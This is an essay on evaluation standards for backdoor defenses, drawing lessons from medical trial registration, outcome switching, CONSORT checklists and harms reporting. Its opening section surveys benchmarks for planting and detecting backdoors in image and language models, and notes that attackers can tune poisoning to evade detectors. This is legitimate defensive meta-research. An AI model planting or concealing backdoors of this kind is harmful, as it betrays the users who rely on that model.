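TrojanZoo, an earlier attempt to standardise these tests, covers 8 attacks and 14 defenses. BackdoorBench followed in 2022 with 8 attacks and 9 defenses, and by 2024 it had grown to 20 attacks and 32 defenses. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, describe 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defense, across four datasets, four models and five poisoning rates. They built the benchmark because researchers were comparing new methods with only a few earlier ones, on few datasets, partly because the earlier methods were hard to reimplement.

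Wu and colleagues left out methods that were hard to reproduce, including some whose results varied randomly under identical settings. Excluding them is sensible for a software library, but it removes some of the least reliable methods from the comparison. A shared benchmark can also spread its own mistakes, as BackdoorBench did with its faulty training schedules.

Published figures for the same defense can be almost impossible to reconcile when papers don't use common settings. Two rival teams tested NAD on CIFAR-10 against an attack that both call Trojan. Yin and colleagues reported an ASR of 3.6%, while *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reported 99.8%. Their results for NAD against BadNets were only about three points apart, at 1.7% and 4.9%. Both Trojan figures could be correct, because the teams trained their models differently, but a reader who saw only one would get a false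 idea of how reliable NAD is.

Researchers who propose a defense also have little reason to double-check a rival's bad result. Yin and colleagues give CBD's average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 as 64.53%, nearly double the 32.8% average of their six individual results for it. The printed average is identical to CBD's result against the Blended attack, so this is probably a copying error.

### Language models

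Abad and colleagues tested only images, and there appears to be no independent rerun of similar breadth for language models. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard pipeline for planting and testing backdoors in language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) credits it mainly with findings about attacks, such as signs that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them.

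Most comparisons of defenses come from people proposing a new one, and the new one usually wins. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), the best method is Locphylax, which the paper introduces. Seven months later, *BackFlush* (2026) compared seven existing defenses, including Locphylax, with two versions of a new method, which ranked first or second on every measure.

Two narrower studies come from researchers who had no rival defense to promote. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested only two defenses, CROW and CleanGen, against five attacks on Llama 2 models, using the code and settings supplied by the defenses' inventors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues examined methods for detecting backdoored models that do well on standard benchmarks. They varied how the attacker plants the backdoor and found that detection depends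 heavily on how intensively the attacker trains the model on the poisoned data. Benchmark designers set that intensity, but a real attacker could choose whatever level the detector handles worst.

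## Did trial registration reduce outcome switching in medicine?

The best-known evidence that registration works comes from research on heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers had registered all 25 later trials there before publishing their results, but none of the 30 earlier ones.

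### Heart trials before and after 2000

Selective choice of the primary outcome could explain the drop. Without a registry entry, a team could measure many outcomes and present the most flattering one as primary without leaving a trace. Kaplan and Irvin found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the later teams had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate of 57%.

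Some of those 12 benefits may be flukes. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each outcome, half of it in the treatment's favour. A useless drug tested on 12 independent outcomes therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%, of showing at least one significant "benefit". Outcomes in a real trial are usually related, which lowers the figure, but many trials measure more than 12, which raises it.

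This shows only that the later teams had the opportunity to switch outcomes. Kaplan and Irvin did not compare the 30 early papers with their original plans, so we don't know whether any of the 17 successes came from a switched outcome. We also can't use their data to separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000, because none of the early trials had been registered in advance and all of the later ones had.

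Much did change between the earlier and later trials. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, partly because some of the early trials had found treatments that worked. One of them, the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, found fewer deaths from any cause, which is unlikely to be a minor outcome that the team picked from a long list. Once such drugs are routine, a new drug has to improve on them. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

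Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one rival explanation for the drop in positive results, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. The share using a placebo was 60% before 2000 and 64% after. A rough count from the published list of trials suggests that little of the drop came from later trials having harder targets, such as preventing heart attacks instead of lowering blood pressure. Among trials whose primary outcome was death, a heart attack or a similar event, 7 of 14 early ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

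"Registered" here also means only that a trial was registered before publication. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov existed, so many must have been registered when they were already under way. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change.

### Registered and unregistered trials from the same years

Comparing registered with unregistered trials from the same period removes most of the problem of era. The results are much less striking.

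*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) examined 137 reports of trials of 25 cancer drugs that the FDA newly approved between 2000 and 2005. Cancer researchers adopted registration early, so the sample contained both registered and unregistered trials. Reports of registered trials were no less likely to favour the new drug. After adjustment for sample size, sponsorship and other features, their odds of a favourable result were 1.29 times those of the other reports (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 3.08). The interval includes a near-halving of the odds, so the study rules out only a very large benefit from registration. Rasmussen and colleagues also counted a trial as registered if its entry dated from any year before its results were published, so researchers could have written some entries after seeing data.

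A study of acupuncture trials, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (2019), also found no clear sign that registration reduced biased reporting. The primary outcome was statistically significant in 53% of 110 registered trials and 56% of 59 unregistered ones. It was significant slightly more often in trials registered before they started than in the rest (58% against 51%), but both differences could easily be due to chance.

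Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, did find a difference between registered and unregistered trials. They examined 486 trials from ten leading American specialist journals that all claimed to require registration. Among trials whose results they could classify, 31 of 35 unregistered ones (89%) had favourable findings, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%).

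This gap may reflect who registers more than the effect of registration. The unregistered trials were more often small or lacked randomisation, and both kinds tended to produce favourable results. If registration works by committing researchers to their outcomes in advance, it should have no effect on a team that registers after it could have seen its first results. By subtraction from the published totals, 42 of 61 such late-registered trials (69%) had favourable findings, much closer to the 64% for trials registered in time than to the 89% for unregistered ones. With only 61 trials the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers who register, even late, differ from those who never do. Gopal and colleagues also cite a larger study of unselected trials that found only a marginal association between registration and favourable findings.

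In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, the economists Decker and Ottaviani (2023) examined results that drug developers had posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. Among trials not registered in advance, they found a jump in the number of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. Such a jump has no natural explanation, so it is a sign that somebody selected or adjusted results.

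*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examines psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. According to HT World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, this effect has declined since 2005, when journals began to require registration. This design is better than a plain before-and-after comparison because the drugs stay the same. But the decline coincides with other changes, and Oostrom attributes much of the sponsorship effect to unpublished trials. Registration may therefore have reduced missing trials more than it reduced outcome switching.

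### Registry entries compared with papers

Researchers can look for outcome switching directly by comparing a paper with its registry entry, and they have now done this for thousands of trials. They count discrepancies, which include changes that the authors disclosed or had good reasons to make.

Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 such studies. In the median study, 31% of trials had a primary outcome in the paper that differed from the one in the registry. Researchers can edit a registry entry, and the registry keeps the old versions, so the rate depended on which version the checkers used. Eighteen studies used the version that was current when they checked and found a median of 26%. Six used the outcome registered before enrolment began and found 41%. Jones and colleagues infer that researchers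 often change the registry to match the paper. This isn't certain, because the two groups of studies covered different trials, but *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, a descriptive study, supports it. It found that 19 of 87 registry entries had an altered primary outcome, and that the publications justified only eight of these changes. Nine of the 19 were retrospective changes to entries that researchers had originally made on time.

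The 2023 meta-analysis that supplied the tremor example, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, is much larger. It pools 70 articles that checked primary outcomes in 6,314 studies, almost all of them medical. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% have one in a secondary outcome. The range for primary outcomes describes the average across articles. Individual articles vary far more, and a new one could be expected to report anything from 10% to 68%. Only 4% to 19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one.

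When checkers could tell whether a changed outcome favoured a statistically significant result, 49% to 66% of the changes did. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, tried to measure how such changes affected the size of the reported benefit. In a random sample of trials published from 2011 to 2015, they found that 130 of 389 (33%) had changed a primary outcome. The most common change, found in 66 trials, was to omit the registered primary outcome from the paper or stop labelling it as primary. Another 40 trials introduced a new primary outcome in the paper.

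Trials with an outcome change reported effects about 16% larger than trials without one. When Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two treatment groups, the difference shrank to 4%, which chance could easily explain. A few of the excluded trials may have driven the original result, because a trial with several groups can contribute several comparisons to the analysis. Switching could also distort effects most in these trials, because they offer more results to choose from. The data don't show which explanation is right.

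Outcome switching looks about as common in newer samples as in older ones. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, found discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials (27%) published in gastroenterology and liver disease journals between 2017 and 2021. An earlier study of the field found 14%, but the difference is poor evidence that standards declined. The earlier study covered different journals, and Jones and colleagues list it among those that did not use the outcomes registered before enrolment, a method that tends to give lower figures. In malaria research, *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) reports that primary outcomes differed completely from the registered ones in 27% of 466 papers and partly in another 21%. Only four papers gave specific reasons. A 2026 review of exercise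 after knee replacement, *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, found only 13 trials registered in advance. Four of them reported a single primary outcome that matched a single, unaltered one in the registry.

*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) cites some higher figures. One study of stroke trials published from 2020 to 2022 found selective reporting in 72 of 82 (88%), and a 2025 study found suspected selective reporting in 138 of 287 trials (48%). The stroke figure covers every outcome, not just the primary ones, so a trial with more outcomes has more chances to be counted. The paper also describes a study that found less bias. A search for the plans of 600 trials turned up 123, and of these, 110 (89%) were judged to have no risk of biased reporting of the primary outcome and only six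 to have a high risk. Researchers whose plans are easy to find are probably more careful than average, and a judgement about bias is more lenient than a count of every mismatch.

Some mismatches between registries and papers are clerical. *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols*, a study of late-stage cancer trials, also examined the protocol, the full internal plan of a trial. The registered primary outcome was identical to the protocol's in 92% of trials. In the other 8%, a paper that followed its protocol would appear to have switched outcomes. Errors at that rate could explain part of the usual figure of about a third, but not most of it.

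### COMPare and the journals' replies

Most of this research appeared years after the trials, too late for corrections to make much difference. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford tried to correct papers as they came out. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT.

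For each trial, one researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, the researcher used the last registry entry before the start. A second researcher verified the coding, and a senior team member then repeated it. If the authors had openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

The papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 primary outcomes (76%) prespecified in the 67 trials. They reported 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues found reporting that needed correction in 58 trials and wrote to the journal about each one.

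| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

Journals with more accurate reporting were not more willing to publish criticism. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every critical letter. The *BMJ* had the worst record, though it was based on only four outcomes, and published online both letters it received. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, but after an average of 150 days.

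The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never "required authors to comply with CONSORT". It said it lacked the space to report every outcome, although its papers had reported 63 undeclared new ones. It also suggested that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol, a task that had taken a trained team up to seven hours. *JAMA* wrote that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for those who run the registries. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* said that they relied mainly on protocols, but none of their five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. The *Annals* editors also posted a warning under four of the letters against trusting COMPare's assessments.

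Some of the disagreement was about facts, and COMPare was assessing criticism of its own work. The *New England Journal of Medicine* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues replied that none of the six was an error. In one case, the editors had apparently confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it. The team put all its coding sheets online, where critics could check them, and acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies.

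Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the researchers' side of the correspondence in a companion paper. Twenty teams replied to the 23 published letters, and nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Several teams seemed not to know the rule. One argued that it had specified its outcomes before unblinding, when nobody yet knew which patients had received which treatment, but CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after the trial has started. For the same trial, the checkers found conflicting sets of "prespecified" outcomes in different places. Other teams replied that they had no wish to manipulate their findings. That may well be true, but readers cannot verify it, and registration exists so that they don't have to rely on such assurances.

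Of the 58 letters, one led the *BMJ* to formally correct a trial's outcome reporting. *Annals of Internal Medicine* corrected a statement that a protocol was available on request, after the company behind the trial told COMPare that the protocol was confidential. The COMPare team had planned to continue monitoring after the first six weeks but gave up because of the workload and the rejections.

### Easier to detect, but not clearly rarer

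COMPare could not have existed without registries. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so for the others a registry entry was usually the only public record of the researchers' plans. Registration lets outsiders find and count switched outcomes, but backdoor research has no such record.

Whether switching has become rarer is harder to establish, because trials that predate registries have no registry entries to compare with their papers. The nearest substitute is the protocol, which ethics committees and funders received long before there were registries. Jones and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, which covered three comparisons of protocols with papers. These found discrepancies in primary outcomes in 33% to 67% of trials, whereas three comparisons of registry entries with papers found 18%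 to 31%. The difference may not reflect an improvement, because a protocol is far more detailed than a registry entry, so a checker will find more departures from it even if researchers behave the same way.

Outcome switching shows little sign of having declined during the period of registration. The 2023 meta-analysis found no trend towards fewer discrepancies in more recent articles (p = 0.83). The test could have missed a decline, because it used the year of the article rather than the years of the trials, and one article may cover a decade of trials. The search also ended in December 2019. Still, Jones and colleagues found a median discrepancy rate of 38% in eight studies limited to trials published after 2007, and the samples from 2017 onwards don't suggest that the problem has gone away.

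There could have been some progress even if the rate of discrepancies held steady. Perhaps researchers used to swap a failed primary outcome for a successful one and now mostly change the time of measurement, which also counts as a discrepancy. In the trials that Shang and colleagues checked, a change of timing was the most common kind, at 32 of 76. Nobody has comparable figures for the years before registration.

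A vague registry entry can also make switching undetectable. Gopal and colleagues could not compare 13% of their registered trials with the papers because the registered outcome was too poorly specified. Chen and colleagues had to exclude a similar share. Even an outcome that sounds specific can leave researchers a lot of freedom. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". The treatment appeared to cut the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition and by only 6% under another. A team could register "bleeding", choose among the eight definitions after seeing the data, and pass any comparison with the registry. Registering "ASR" would leave similar freedom. In the invented example of the truck classifier, Defense A's attack success rate was 5% or about 13% depending on which images the experimenters counted.

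Being able to detect outcome switching also does little if nobody checks for it. Of the 89 articles in the 2023 meta-analysis, only COMPare tried to correct the published record. Jones and colleagues cite evidence that peer reviewers do not routinely consult registries. A later experiment that sent reviewers the registry information found no effect on discrepancies. Some trials did not meet even the basic registration requirement. Gopal and colleagues found that 10% of the trials in their ten journals were unregistered, and 23% of the registered trials had entered the registry more than 30 days after enrolment began.

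At COMPare's pace, checking the 183 defense papers in the *SoK* survey would take about 180 to 1,300 hours, a serious burden for a machine-learning conference. Goldacre and colleagues think journals could do it faster, since an editor can send an apparent discrepancy back to the authors, while an outside critic has to be nearly certain before writing a letter.

### Whether sponsors post their results

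If a law requires sponsors to post results on a public website, leaving the registered primary outcome out of the paper no longer hides its result. Rasmussen and colleagues argued from their study of cancer trials that registries should contain full results as well as plans.

By the FDA's figures, 29.6% of US trials past their reporting deadline had not posted results, so about 70% had. The 70% overstates compliance somewhat because it includes results posted years late. The FDA has used its powers so rarely that sponsors probably comply more because of habit, reputation and reminders than fear of punishment. The British penalties are too recent for compliance figures to be very informative.

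The share is similar in malaria research, where 382 of 544 registered trials (70%) had led to a report, in a journal or elsewhere. Large publicly funded trials have a higher publication rate. Kaplan and Irvin found published main results for 88% of the heart trials they searched for, and they cite the institute's estimate of 97% for its most expensive trials.

Posted results do not always match the published ones. Prieto and colleagues cite a comparison of 110 trials that had both. Descriptions of the primary outcome were inconsistent in 15% of the trials, and its values differed in 20%. A reader who finds such a conflict may need the protocol to resolve it. *Publication of Results of Registered Trials With Published Study Protocols, 2011-2022* explains that American rules now require sponsors of many trials of regulated products, and of trials funded by the National Institutes of Health,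 to post the protocol with the results.

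## Did reporting checklists make trial reports, and reports of harm, more complete?

Medicine has used checklists for three decades to change reporting habits such as leaving out execution time. By 2012, more than 600 journals endorsed CONSORT, the checklist for reporting randomised trials.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the largest body of evidence, a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The main analysis compared trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT with trials in journals that didn't, on 27 measures of completeness: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four sub-items on blinding and a total score. Endorsing journals reported trials more completely on 25 of the 27 measures. Five of these differences were statistically significant at the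 1% level, which the reviewers chose because many of the evaluations were weak.

The table gives the four individual items with a significant difference and the two on which endorsing journals did no better. A ratio of 1.5 means the share of trials reporting the item adequately was one and a half times as high in endorsing journals.

| What the trial report should describe | Ratio | 99% confidence interval |
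|---|---|---|
| How staff were kept from knowing the next patient's group | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background and rationale | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| The treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

The fifth significant result was the total score, which was about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher in endorsing journals. The small gain for background and rationale was no longer significant when the reviewers excluded evaluations that did not strictly fit their definition of endorsement.

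Allocation concealment, the first item in the table, matters because a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug can hold back a sicker patient and enrol a healthier one, which makes the drug look better than it is. The ratio of 1.81 reflects an improvement from a low base. In *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) report that 45% of trials in endorsing journals described allocation concealment completely, compared with 22% in the others. Readers still could not judge it for more than half of the trials in endorsing journals.

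We can't be sure that endorsement caused even this gain, because none of the evaluations used a randomised design. Journals that endorse CONSORT may be stricter in general. Shamseer and colleagues found some evidence for this in the author instructions of 168 leading journals. Of those that mentioned CONSORT, 86% also mentioned trial registration, compared with 24% of the rest. Eleven evaluations avoided this problem by comparing the same journals before and after endorsement, but reporting may have been improving everywhere during that time. The evaluations' results also varied more than chance would explain. Three of the five people who wrote the summary disclosed that they led the CONSORT group.

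Other faults in the evidence could hide a benefit. The review counted a journal as an endorser even if it had only published an editorial in favour of CONSORT or recommended it to authors. Of the 106 leading journals that mentioned CONSORT in 2014, only 44 required authors to use it and only 38 required a completed checklist. Turner and colleagues could not find out how many editors checked that authors had complied. The modest results are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a strictly enforced checklist. There is less evidence on other checklists. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* cites a systematic review of nine reporting guidelines that reached no firm conclusion about the effect of endorsement.

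### Requiring authors to complete a checklist

A much stronger test comes from animal research. ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) is a checklist for experiments on live animals. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* into two groups. The journal told authors in one group that their manuscript could not advance until they had filled in the ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they had addressed each item. It handled the other group as usual. The authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment.

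The checklist requirement was loosely enforced. A manuscript went ahead even if its authors ignored two requests for the checklist, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Still, 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group came with a completed checklist.

*PLOS ONE* accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, marked each one against 38 sub-items. The primary outcome was the share of papers that satisfied every relevant sub-item, and no paper in either group did. That target was extremely demanding, so the results for individual sub-items are more informative. The median paper satisfied 36.8% of them without the checklist and 39.5% with it, a gain of about one sub-item. The checklist also increased the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

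Only one sub-item showed a statistically significant improvement. The share of papers that described the animals' living conditions, such as temperature, lighting and food, rose from 52% to 74%. Fewer than 2% of papers in each group reported adverse events, and about 19% in each reported whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had been treated. The share that reported whether the researchers had assigned animals at random rose from 29% to 42%, but Hair and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. They had planned the trial to detect jumps of about 20 percentage points in a single sub-item, so it could have missed smaller gains.

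Living conditions are easy to report because every laboratory knows them and they are rarely embarrassing. A defense's execution time is similarly easy to report, so even an unverified checklist might prompt more authors to include it. An adaptive attack that defeated the defense is more like an adverse event, and the trial gives little reason to think that such a checklist would lead authors to report it.

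Authors can also complete a checklist inaccurately. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) randomly selected 12 randomised trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a specialised version of CONSORT, for example because they randomised groups of people instead of individuals, but none of the six used it. Blanco and colleagues checked the other six checklists against the published papers on six core items, and only one checklist matched its paper on every item.

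In one of the mismatches, the authors had ticked the item on allocation concealment but wrote only that someone had made a card for each possible sequence and picked one blindly. A reader can't tell from this whether anyone could have known the assignment too early, though the authors may have thought it was enough. Some of CONSORT's wording also invited mistakes. The item on blinding began "If done", which researchers who had run an unblinded trial could read as permission to say nothing. Twelve papers are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but they do show that a completed checklist doesn't guarantee adequate reporting. Blanco and colleagues suspect that the presence of a checklist may falsely reassure editors and reviewers.

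*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018 and found a similar problem. Only 18 claimed to follow ARRIVE, and none came close to satisfying all of it. Three included a checklist, in which some authors marked important information, such as the animals' health, as "not relevant". A checklist for backdoor defenses would need a similar option, because clean accuracy is irrelevant to a method that only scans models. Someone would then have to judge whether each author had used the option correctly.

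If authors leave items out because the checklists confuse them, better software might help. WebCONSORT is an online tool that gives authors the items from the various versions of CONSORT that apply to their trial. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) tested it on manuscripts that authors were revising for journals. According to *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* (Cobo and González, 2016), the tool raised the share of items reported by four percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10), while the researchers had hoped for 15. The researchers also found that about a third of the manuscripts that editorial staff had identified as randomised trials were not randomised trials. A conference with rules only for defense papers would also depend on someone correctly identifying them, and would have to decide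 which submissions count.

COBWEB, another writing aid based on CONSORT, had more success. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) tested it in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes the improvement in completeness as moderate.

### Asking peer reviewers to check

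Journals could instead ask peer reviewers to look for missing items, which costs almost nothing. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. The first trial used manuscripts reporting finished trials at seven journals. For half of the manuscripts, reviewers received an extra email that briefly explained the ten most important and poorly reported CONSORT items and asked them to check for these items and request any that were missing.

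The published papers adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. The difference of 2.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). The second trial did the same for trial protocols, using ten items from SPIRIT, the equivalent checklist. The protocols adequately reported 46.1% of the items with the reminder and 45.6% without it, so reviewers could have pointed out many more missing items.

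Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers are too busy to take on another task and may know the checklists no better than authors do. Authors may also have ignored reviewers who asked for the missing items.

Medical registries at first refused to register the two trials because neither measured a health outcome in people, so the team used the Open Science Framework, a general-purpose repository. Backdoor researchers would presumably have to do the same or set up their own registry.

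Older evidence from the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* is similar. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools two trials at the journal, covering 152 manuscripts, in which reviewers used a reporting checklist. Final manuscripts scored 0.19 standard deviations higher with the checklist (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.61), which is compatible with a moderate benefit or none.

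Reviewers could also help catch switched outcomes, but many never look at the registry. In a survey, *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, only about a third of 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial had examined its registry entry. Most of the reasons the others gave were that it was difficult or inconvenient to access. Of the reviewers who found a discrepancy, 89% said they mentioned it in their comments, and 20% advised the editor not to accept the paper.

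Giving reviewers the registered information along with the manuscript removed the inconvenience but did not solve the problem. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*. The conference abstract, *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, describes a stepped-wedge trial at 13 leading medical journals. In such a trial, every group starts with the usual practice and switches to the new one at a randomly chosen time, so researchers can separate the effect of the change from any general trend.

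Agreement between registered and published outcomes was six percentage points lower when reviewers were sent registry data, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 27 points lower to 15 points higher. The trial therefore does not support sending reviewers the data, although it does not rule out a useful improvement. The reminder trials had narrower intervals and are better evidence that reminding reviewers does little.

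### Reports of harm

The loss of clean accuracy from a backdoor defense resembles the harm from a treatment, so the most relevant part of medicine's record is its reporting of harms. Under CONSORT's 2004 harms extension, authors had to do much more than list side effects. They had to explain how and when they had looked for harms, how they had decided whether the treatment was responsible, and what would have made them stop the trial. They also had to state how many patients each analysis included and how they had handled repeated events in the same patient, and to discuss benefits and harms in a balanced way.

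Shamseer and colleagues found that in 2014, only nine of 168 leading journals mentioned the harms extension in their instructions to authors, and five required it.

Hodkinson and colleagues collected seven studies that had checked almost 800 trials in total against the extension. Results varied widely between medical fields and journals. None of 41 trials of blood pressure treatments defined its adverse events adequately, though all appeared in journals that endorsed CONSORT, compared with 59% of 102 drug trials in five leading general journals. The share that properly described how researchers collected data on harms ranged from 10% in the blood pressure trials to 89% in another sample from leading journals.

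This shows that reporting was often poor, but it gives little evidence about whether the extension had improved it. Hodkinson and colleagues did not examine changes over time, and three of the seven studies included trials from before 2004.

Reporting of harms in leading medical journals still had large gaps a decade after the harms extension appeared. Phillips, Hazell and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, examined 184 reports of drug trials published in the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* between September 2015 and September 2016. None cited the extension, and 89% included only some of the adverse events collected.

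Some selection is unavoidable, since a trial can record more adverse events than it has patients. But authors used many different rules to select them. About a quarter of the reports selected events by how common they were, for example those affecting more than a certain percentage of patients in either group. Others selected by severity, by seriousness or by whether the treatment seemed to be the cause, and many combined several rules. In 3% of the reports, Phillips and colleagues could not identify the rule.

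Such a rule can hide a real harm if authors choose it after seeing the data. For example, if liver damage affects 4% of patients on a new drug and 1% of those on placebo, authors could leave it out of the paper by setting the threshold at 5% instead of 3%. Only 31% of the reports described a planned analysis of adverse events in their methods.

Even the reported harms were often hard to interpret. In 84% of the trials, a patient who had the same reaction ten times counted the same as a patient who had it once. Nearly half of the reports tested for significant differences in harms, although trials are usually too small for such tests. In one trial with 171 patients, the authors concluded that adverse events had not increased significantly, but Phillips and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 13% chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points. In 24% of reports,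 readers could not tell whether there had been no serious adverse events or the authors had left them out.

Under the 2022 version of the harms checklist, authors should state explicitly if they observed no harms. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* (Behroozian, Ripan and colleagues, 2024) used that version to assess 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery. Eleven trials reported harms, 21 reported that there were none, and 26 did neither. The median trial satisfied 33% of the applicable items, and the range was 16% to 83%. The average score was 38% in journals that endorsed CONSORT and 34% in the others, a difference that chance could explain.

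The 33% score measures more than harms, because the checklist includes general items such as whether the title identifies the study as a randomised trial. The score also may not be typical of other fields, since cosmetic surgery has few trials and, according to Behroozian and colleagues, a reputation for weak evidence. Only three of the 58 trials appeared after the 2022 version was published, so the study can't show whether that version works.

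Trials of COVID-19 vaccines reported harms considerably better. Yuniar, Pratiwi and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse Events Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials of COVID-19 Vaccine*, assessed 61 of them against 21 items based on the 2004 extension. The median trial satisfied 15. All 61 reported on deaths and serious adverse events, even when there were none. Reporting was weaker on more technical points, and only six trials explained how they had handled repeated events.

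Researchers running other trials had neglected the same extension, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Most of the vaccine trials were early trials, in which safety is a main question, and the vaccines were going to healthy people under intense public scrutiny. Researchers seem to report harms well when harms are what everyone wants to know about, whereas readers of backdoor defense papers mostly want to know about ASR.

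Some harms are missing from papers because nobody measured them. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 249 trials of exercise for chronic back pain, only 12 of which measured adverse events systematically. In another review, about 20% of 97 trials of psychological treatments for back pain reported on adverse events, and most of those said that none had occurred. That is hard to believe, because some people will fall ill during any trial. In a trial of paracetamol for back pain, about 20% of the patients on placebo reported an adverse event.

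Researchers often don't collect data on harms because they assume the treatment is safe. One team studying physical therapy for back pain said it hadn't collected adverse event data partly because the therapy was low-risk, although the flowchart in its paper showed that 20 participants had died. The deaths may have had nothing to do with the therapy, but without the data nobody can properly compare harms between the groups.

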